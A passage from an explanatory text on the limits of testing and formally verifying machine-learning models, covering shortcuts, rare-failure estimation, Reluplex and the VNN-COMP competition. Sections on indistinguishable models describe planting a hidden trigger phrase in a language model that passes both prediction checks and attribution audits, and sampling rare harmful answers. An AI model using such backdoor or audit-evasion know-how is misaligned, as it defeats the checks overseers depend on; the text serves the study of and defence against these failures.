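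The list also makes the effects of a repair predictable. A Dutch hospital might consider raising the LDH threshold from 365 to 443 to stop the tree from predicting death for so many survivors. The change would affect only patients with readings from 365 up to 443, who would go on to the questions about CRP and lymphocytes. According to Chatterjee and colleagues' figures, 443 was the median LDH of the Dutch patients who died, so predicting about half of the deaths would then depend on the other two tests, and the tree would miss some that it now predicts. The hospital could count these regressions in its records before changing anything.

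The committee can't tell from the list which leaves to doubt. Doctors objected to the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew about asthma. The rule that a high LDH predicts death fits what they know, so a committee reading Yan's tree in 2020 might well have approved the leaf that failed in France. Reading a model helps catch rules that look wrong, but finding rules that look right and fail elsewhere requires testing them on patients from other places.

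Once the tree had failed, though, one threshold and a table of quartiles were enough to work out why. Pomerleau had to test a small network extensively to discover that it was using the grass to steer. When a large network fails in a new hospital, its users can't look up which of its rules misclassified the survivors.

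## Why testing does not produce a list of failures

A tester who can read a decision tree can use its leaves to plan the tests. For a tree with eight leaves, the tester can collect 50 past cases for each one, compare the predictions with what happened, and then stop, because every case falls into one of those eight leaves. This plan matters most for rare groups. If only 1 patient in 1,000 reaches a certain leaf, a random sample of 400 patients will probably include none of them, but a tester who can see the leaf knows to look for some.

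The tests are still necessary because everyone in a leaf gets the same prediction, which can be wrong for some of them. In the COVID-19 tree, a quarter of the patients in one of the "survival" leaves died. Fifty cases are enough to detect an error rate like that, but not to identify which patients will get the wrong prediction.

A neural network also groups its inputs by which neurons are on, but there can be so many groups that nearly every test case would be the only one in its group. A correct answer on such a case would not be direct evidence about any other case.

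In *DeepXplore* (2017), Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute called neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input switches on. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where testers measure the share of lines of code their tests have run, because a line that never runs can hide any bug. But full coverage of a network can mean very little. In the two-sensor alarm, readings of 23 and 20 switch on one neuron, and readings of 20 and 23 switch on the other. The network passes both tests, which together reach 100% coverage, but nobody has yet tried two readings of 90.

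Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea on larger networks in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). When they generated test sets to raise coverage, the tests revealed fewer defects and looked less like natural inputs. Other researchers proposed finer measures, such as how much of each neuron's activity range the tests reached. These measures still mostly treat neurons one at a time, but a network's answer depends on how its neurons combine.

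Testers can instead group inputs by what people see in them, such as the subject of a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how well this works. It has 136 families of four easy questions, and the questions in each family differ only in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. If models failed because they lacked a skill, a model that failed one question would usually fail the other three. But among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others. Most families with any failure had failures on just one question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed attempts. Human checkers had found the same logic in all four questions, so whatever made that one harder for the models was not obvious to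 people.

### Shortcuts and equal test scores

Pomerleau's network had learned to steer by the grass at the roadside. This was a shortcut, a rule that gives the same answers as the intended one on the training and test data but different answers elsewhere. No test on pictures held back from the same grassy roads, however large, could have exposed it, because the two rules always agree on such pictures.

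The best-known medical example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), in which John Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other. A network could therefore score well by identifying the source of an X-ray, and ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. Other networks trained to recognise the hospital were right more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians use to show left from right. The pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.93 on held-back X-rays from the same two systems and 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

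Many teams repeated this mistake when COVID-19 arrived, building detectors from X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Alex DeGrave and colleagues found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021) that such detectors appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals.

A shortcut can even raise the test score, so a developer who watches only accuracy would see an improvement. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) planted a shortcut in a model that predicted which messages on the Telegram network people would forward widely. They added a rare piece of wording to some of the widely forwarded messages in the training data. As they raised the share of widely forwarded messages with this wording from zero to 80%, accuracy on matching validation data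 rose from 0.73 to 0.89, because the wording made the task easier. When they then added the wording to arbitrary messages, the model misclassified 88% of them as widely forwarded, up from 28%.

Current language models sometimes make errors that look like shortcuts too. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that made the question different. The textbook answer to a famous riddle is correct for almost every copy of the riddle likely to be in the model's training data.

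Even without an obvious shortcut, a test score may leave open which rule a model has learned. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), and introduced it with a simple model of an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and recover at a rate γ. Early on, the number of infected people grows in proportion to

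e^((β − γ)t)

where t is time, so early case counts reveal the difference between the two rates but not the rates themselves. With invented numbers, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 give the same early curve as β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1. But the eventual size of the epidemic depends on the ratio β/γ. The first pair leads to about 68% of the population becoming infected and the second to about 94%. A forecaster could fit the early data perfectly with either.

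D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on the standard test, but their accuracy varied much more on stress tests, such as pixelated versions of the pictures. The team found similar differences between medical models when the pictures came from a type of camera not used in training. The copies in effect belong to one Rashomon set, and a developer who trains a single copy gets one of them at random.

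Newer models with similar test scores can also behave very differently. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several small language models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully, and Phi-4 answered 1.0%. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, with some randomness in the choice of words, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, Qwen to 63.9% and Phi-4 to 27.1%. A tester who took only one answer per request would have rated all three about equally safe. These differences are not underspecification in D'Amour's strict sense, because the models come from different companies.

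### How much a clean run of tests can prove

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure, and let p be the unknown share of inputs on which it fails. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The bound on the failure rate is about 1% after 300 clean tests and 0.1% after 3,000. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. One failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

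The rule suits black boxes because it requires no knowledge of how the model works, but confirming a very low failure rate takes an enormous number of tests. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this point about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common target for such software is less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers in parallel.

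Butler and Finelli also concluded that running several versions of a program, each written by a separate team, would not reduce the testing needed. If three versions each fail in one hour out of 1,000, and do so independently, all three will fail together in one hour out of a billion. But separate teams make some of the same mistakes, and showing that their failures are independent enough would take as much testing as before. The spatial question that 15 of 18 models failed suggests that separately built networks may also share mistakes, since those models came from three competing companies.

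Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Even safe cars would probably be involved in some deaths over such distances, and they calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A bigger fleet would take less time, but the miles count only for the software that drove them, so after a repair the company must start again or find another way to justify counting the old miles.

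All these figures depend on the assumption that future inputs will come from the same source as the tests, in the same proportions. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of input, which makes up one in a million test inputs. A run of 100,000 tests will probably find no failures and give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate, which is correct for inputs like the tests. If the model is then used where that kind of input makes up 1 in 100, its failure rate will be more than 300 times the bound. The tests must also be independent of each other. If 3,000 tests consist of 30 questions in 100 wordings each, they may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent tests.

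This makes it hard to supply the figures that users want. Williams (2026) found in *From Process to Evidence* that official documents about New York's courts call for error rates and "do-not-use" lists that do not exist for legal AI. Lawyers need to know how well a particular tool does on a particular task, so a single error rate for the tool wouldn't be enough.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

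A failure that is rare per message can still occur every day in a widely used model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times daily. Ordinary sampling measures such small probabilities poorly. Liu and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 may take about a million samples, only about ten of which would show the behaviour. If the probability is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no examples, so they usually cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

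Researchers have tried to get around this by measuring how close each test came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a language model can give many different answers to the same prompt. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if every answer in the test is harmless, some prompts will have come closer to a bad answer than others. They convert p into a score:

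ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a threshold often falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore divides −log p by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so the factor is 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 2.67 for the worst prompt in 10,000, a probability of about 1 in 460, and once more gives 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, or about 1 in 60. Tests in which the behaviour probably never occurred can thus be used to predict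 that a larger set of prompts will include one that produces it fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. In a smaller experiment that measured the probabilities by sampling many full answers, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

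The method extends the test to a larger number of prompts but still assumes that they come from the same source. Even if they do, it can miss a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a harmful kind that makes up one prompt in a hundred million. A million test prompts would probably include none, while ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred. The straight line would then describe only the other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

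They responded by training models so that the highest risk scores follow the line, which reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. The training uses a large set of inputs to represent future use, so it presumably can't correct for a kind of input that is also missing from that set.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a narrower question whose true answer they could find. They estimated how often a language model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) would be a particular token, using three very small models and eight sources of random text. To find the true probabilities, they first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source. They then chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method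 only 65,536 runs.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which means drawing inputs from an altered source that makes the event more likely, then correcting the estimate for the change. If an input x has probability p(x) in the original source and q(x) in the altered one, each occurrence of the event counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For example, if 5 out of 500 altered samples show the event, and each of those 5 was 1,000 times as likely as in the original source, the estimate is 5/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000.

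The other two methods extrapolate from the network's internal activity. One splits the final activity on each input into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the parts vary independently. The other fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the winning score. Both versions of importance sampling did best, the pairing method came next, and the bell curve method was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

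Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising, because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the event. They give the example of a program that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from the input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is infeasible, but one can easily estimate how often that code will occur by treating the outputs as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in the comparison. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring formula could not handle, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. In practice, nobody would know those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu used a score that accepts zeros. On the rarest events, the importance sampling methods often found no example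 and returned zero, while recombination gave estimates that were too high.

Their own method divides a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. A one-in-a-billion event, for instance, can be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. It usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but recombination did better when underestimates counted for much more. For a safety check, an estimate of zero is the most dangerous error because it makes the system look safe.

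Two other methods estimate the probability of rare answers to a fixed prompt and work on larger models. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers, drawing them from a version of the model they altered to behave less safely. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

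Liu and colleagues leave the model unaltered. They pause many answers partway through, copy those in groups that seem more likely to turn harmful, and drop some of the others. Suppose 2 of 100 half-written answers look suspicious. The method might replace those 2 with 50 copies that together count for 2% of the total, and cut the other 98 to 50 that together count for 98%. If 5 of the 50 copies turn out harmful and none of the other answers do, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 5/50 × 2%, or 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average even if the method is bad at identifying suspicious answers, although it is then less precise.

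Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without running samples. They calculate the distribution of each layer's activity from that of the layer before, and their advantage over sampling grows as the event being estimated becomes rarer. So far they have shown this mainly for networks with random weights, which have not been trained and so have learned no hidden shortcuts.

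All of these methods require somebody to name the behaviour first and have a way to detect it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates estimating how common rare events are from exploring what they are like, and a list of failures requires exploration. A tester who has already listed "offensive first word" can get a good estimate of how often it occurs, but that estimate won't reveal failures nobody thought to look for.

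### Right once and right every time

Even for a known question, one correct answer doesn't show that a model will answer correctly next time. Kelly and colleagues measured how consistently 18 models answer by asking each model their 544 questions six times. The questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, are easy for people. The strict score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. A question that a model gets right five times out of six contributes only 33%, because 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers leave out the wrong one.

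| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart on a single try and more than 29 apart on the strict score. If errors fell at random, GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score would be 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. Its actual strict score is much higher because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries and half from questions that it sometimes got right. A tester needs only one try to find a failure that happens every time, but a single try will usually miss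 a failure that happens one time in six.

The results also depend on how the tester runs the model. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning that Gemini 4 Carbon did before answering, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks. If a company tests a model at one setting and runs it at a cheaper one, the test results may not apply.

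Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so these scores are not everyday error rates. They also don't show that people are more reliable than the models. On a single try without tools, people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models' scores, and nobody asked them the same questions 16 times.

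### Two models that no ordinary test can tell apart

Shakhovska and colleagues prove that some failures will escape testing, however many tests there are, if the tests come from a fixed source. They show that a sound model and a compromised one can agree on every measure computed from the test inputs, the right answers and the models' predictions, including accuracy and every measure of confidence. Yet the compromised model can rely on different features of the input and be much less accurate in use.

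The proof constructs such a pair, and the tank alarm can serve as an example. Give it a third input m, which is 1 when a maintenance switch is on and 0 when it is off, and compare two versions:

sound: alarm if h1 + h2 − 1 > 0

compromised: alarm if h1 + h2 − 1 − 100m > 0

If the switch is off in every test, m is always 0 and the two versions give identical results, however many tests are run. Once the switch is on, the compromised alarm stays silent unless the sensors disagree by more than 101 degrees. In the theorem, m stands for any feature that is absent from the tests and present later, such as a hidden trigger, which is a rare input feature that switches a model to different behaviour. A second theorem covers features that vary slightly during testing. The less they vary, the closer the two models' test results are.

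The proof shows that such pairs exist but, as Shakhovska and colleagues make clear, not how common compromised models are. It also limits the tester to inputs from the chosen source. Someone who turned on the maintenance switch would expose the compromised alarm at once, without reading its weights. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting this kind of failure requires access to the model's structure, and that outsiders can't certify a model against it if they can only send inputs and receive outputs. Both conclusions hold under the theorem's restriction, but real testers can make up inputs that no past user has sent, or have an opponent search for inputs that make the model fail.

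That freedom helps less when there are more possible triggers. The alarm has one switch to try. For a language model, a trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of about 3 × 10²³ phrases, and trying a billion every second would take about ten million years. A tester could not try them all, but might get lucky or guess what an attacker would choose.

Inspecting the model doesn't guarantee finding a failure either. In the Telegram experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues measured how far the importance of each piece of wording had shifted from its importance in a clean reference model. The shift rose from 0.10 to 0.18 as the planted wording took over, but the limit for accepting a model elsewhere in the same work is 0.20, so the captured model would have passed.

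They also planted a trigger phrase in a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. When 20% of one class of training messages contained the phrase, adding it to a new message produced the attacker's chosen answer 99% of the time. Checks on the model's predictions and an audit of its reasons both showed almost no change, because both used clean messages, which did not contain the phrase. The audit measured how much each word in a message contributed to the answer, so it could not measure the effect of a phrase that was absent from every message.

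## Proving that a failure cannot occur

In formal verification, a program tries to prove that a model meets a specification, an exact statement of what its outputs must be, for every input in a described range. The program works from the model's weights and analyzes whole ranges of inputs at once. A proof can therefore cover inputs in the range that nobody has tried, such as a trigger phrase that no tester has typed.

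### Bounds and cases in the two-sensor alarm

Suppose the two-sensor alarm must stay silent whenever both readings are between 0 and 0.8. It does, because such readings can't differ by more than 0.8 and the alarm sounds only for a gap above 1. But this argument relies on knowing that the network measures a gap. A verification program has only the formulas:

h1 = ReLU(x − y)

h2 = ReLU(y − x)

score = h1 + h2 − 1

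The simplest method passes ranges through the network one neuron at a time. Since x − y is between −0.8 and 0.8, h1 is between 0 and 0.8, and so is h2. The score is therefore at most 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. An alarm needs a score above 0, so the program can't rule one out and the proof fails. But no readings produce a score of 0.6, because x would have to exceed y by 0.8 while y exceeded x by 0.8.

The program can still complete the proof by splitting the problem into two cases. If x ≥ y, then h2 is 0 and the score is x − y − 1, which is at most −0.2. If x < y, then h1 is 0 and the score is y − x − 1, which is also at most −0.2. Every pair of readings falls into one of these cases, so the alarm never sounds in this range.

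In the worst case, a proof has to cover all 2ⁿ combinations of n neurons being on or off, but knowing how the network works can reduce that number. A larger alarm might add up the outputs of ten such pairs of neurons, one for each of ten tanks, and sound if the total exceeds 10. Its 20 neurons have about a million combinations. Someone who knows that the two neurons in a pair are never on together can discard all but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them. If they also notice that each pair can therefore output at most 0.8, they don't have to check any cases, because ten pairs can output at most 8.

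Programs can pick up some facts of this kind automatically by using straight lines as bounds instead of ranges. When a neuron's total z is between −0.8 and 0.8, its output never rises above the line that joins the two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.4

So h1 is at most 0.5(x − y) + 0.4, and h2 is at most 0.5(y − x) + 0.4. When the program adds these bounds, x and y cancel, so h1 + h2 is at most 0.8 and the score is at most −0.2. The program proves this without splitting any neurons. In deeper networks, the gap between the lines and the true outputs grows from layer to layer, and the program has to split some neurons.

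Verification can also end in a counterexample. If the readings can go up to 1.2, the specification is false, because x = 1.2 and y = 0 give a score of 0.2. Often, though, the program runs out of time before it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

Proof has an advantage over testing on the compromised alarm, whose score drops by 100 when the maintenance switch is on. A verifier used to check that the alarm sounds for every gap above 2, with the switch in either position, will find the failure at readings of 23 and 20 with the switch on, where the score is −98. The person running it doesn't have to suspect the switch, as long as the range being checked includes both positions.

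### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied case splitting to networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. ACAS Xu uses the positions and speeds of its own aircraft and an intruder to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, engineers trained 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five outputs that score the advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

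Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, even zero failures in that many encounters would only show that the failure rate is below about 2 in a million.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, to search for an input that breaks the specification. It lets neurons temporarily violate the ReLU rule and corrects them one at a time, splitting a neuron into on and off cases only after correcting it five times. It also keeps tightening its bounds on the neurons' totals. If the bounds rule out a positive total, the neuron is off in all the remaining cases and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine whether the others were on or off. One property took only 23,940 splits across 42 networks, a tiny fraction of the possible on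 and off combinations.

They checked ten properties. These are seven of them, with the total running time for the proofs and counterexamples in each row.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 |
| Similar conditions: "clear" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 |
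| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear" (first version) | 42 | 42 proofs | 8 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear" (second version) | 42 | 42 proofs | 3 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 1 proof | 5 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 1 timeout | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | 1 counterexample | 11 |

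The tests produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts, and took about ten days of computing, excluding the timeouts. One counterexample was a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, as simulations had already suggested, and its makers planned to retrain it. The other 35 arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. If the aircraft was already turning, "clear" could score worst even with the intruder far away. The engineers decided that this was acceptable, so the error in those cases was in the specification.

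Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, for every network. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and solving it means making each letter true or false so that every condition holds. A few ReLU neurons can compute whether a condition holds, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every such puzzle quickly. Computer scientists have looked for a fast way to solve these puzzles since the 1970s without finding one. The result is about the worst case, and the networks people train may be easier to verify.

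### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare their verifiers every year in the VNN-COMP competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main track in July 2026 had 3,373 tasks, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines straight-line bounds with case splitting and runs on a graphics processor.

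The competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks, but they are now easy to verify. Reluplex needed almost three hours on average for each proof of the first property in the table. The organisers now allow just under two minutes per task, and α,β-CROWN proved the first dozen tasks in about two seconds each.

The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications, which require the classification to stay the same under small changes to a single pixel in some cases and to every pixel in others.

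The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, though. The competition included two vision transformers, image classifiers of the same general type as today's language models, with only about 70,000 parameters each. The team that proposed them had kept them small and replaced one standard component to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN still settled only 123 of the 200 tasks within the 100-second limit. VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger but uses simpler operations. A transformer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines fit products less closely than they fit ReLU.

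*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to show that GPT-2's next word stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent its input. GPT-2 is a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 54% of the samples, but some of its verdicts in the experiments were wrong. Increasing a safety multiplier from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the known errors and reduced the certified share to 40%. The evidence that 2 is large enough is that searches found no more errors, so the method has some of the weaknesses of testing.

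The verifiers are also programs and can have bugs. On the main track, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its two makers had Claude Code write it in about two months.

Some errors could also go unnoticed, because a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. Those proofs may all be correct, but ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. A false proof would also have been hard to catch, because the team that proposed these tasks had already removed most of the ones for which counterexamples could be found. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program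 can check.

### What nobody can write down

An ACAS Xu specification might require that, in a certain range of positions and speeds, the system never advises the aircraft to turn left just after advising it to turn right. An engineer can write this requirement exactly because the inputs are measured quantities, such as distance and angle, and the outputs are scores for named actions.

Nobody can write a similar specification for "is a cat", because the inputs are pixel values and no known formula picks out the combinations that show a cat. Such a formula would largely remove the need for the network. "Gives honest advice" is even harder to specify, because an answer's honesty depends on what is true, what the model has grounds to believe and what the person asking wants to know.

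Researchers therefore mostly prove something else, called local robustness. They take one input x with a known label and require the same label for every input x′ close to it:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every i, then label(x′) = label(x)

Here i indexes the numbers in the input, such as pixel values, and δ is the largest change allowed to any of them. Katz and colleagues tried this at five points on one ACAS Xu network. At one point they proved robustness for δ = 0.025 and found a counterexample for δ = 0.05. At another, the proof took six seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1.

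Local robustness is a narrow proxy for recognising cats. It covers one picture and its near copies, and a photograph of the same cat from another angle is not a near copy, because most of its pixels differ by far more than δ. If the network mistakes the cat for a dog, a proof can show only that it makes the same mistake on every near copy. Such proofs would not have exposed the flaw in Pomerleau's steering network either. Removing the grass from a roadside takes a large change to the pixels, so the network could have been robust around every training picture and still swerved at the bridge.

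Even this limited guarantee comes with lower accuracy, and it covers only some inputs. Ladner and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, for classifiers trained specifically to be robust and easy to verify. Colour values in these pictures run from 0 to 255. For changes of up to 2, one network classified 84% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66%. For changes of up to 8, the figures were 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these pictures correctly.

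Some of the competition's specifications are meant to be closer to what people care about. One set covers slight movements of a robot's camera, which are more realistic than arbitrary noise, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, one network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier proves that the estimate stays close to the given distance. This proof covers changes in the whole scene, but only in scenes that the first network can draw, so it does not cover fog if that network never draws it.

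A third set concerns sentences, such as questions in which a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted each rewording into a list of 30 numbers and took the smallest box that contains all these points. The verifier must prove that a small classifier assigns every point in the box to the same class. α,β-CROWN produced 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence, so some of the counterexamples may be harmless. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, where the proofs don't apply.

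A proof can also fail to hold for the program that people run. Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 leaves 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same weights. Companies also often compress a model's weights before deploying it, which produces a slightly different network.

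Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee correct results. VNN-COMP changed its rules for borderline cases in 2026. If an output breaks the specification only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that found it gets its points, but the finding can't overturn another tool's proof. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Rounding matters when a proof succeeds by a tiny margin, but it hardly matters for the two-sensor alarm, because the highest score in the range is −0.2 and rounding errors are far smaller than that.

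### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The ten-tank alarm shows how understanding can shorten a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this on 151 very small transformers trained on an easily specified task called Max-of-K. Each network receives K whole numbers from 0 to 63, with K = 4 here, and must output the largest. It has a single attention layer, which gives each input a weight and passes on a weighted mixture.

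The proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network over all possible inputs. There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, so running the network on every one and counting the correct answers is a valid proof. It requires no understanding of how the network works, but its length grows exponentially with the length of the input.

Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks do the task. Each time a number goes up by one, its attention weight is multiplied by about 3.4, so most of the weight goes to the largest number. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output. They wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. These are four of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

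| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers and assume the worst in each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |

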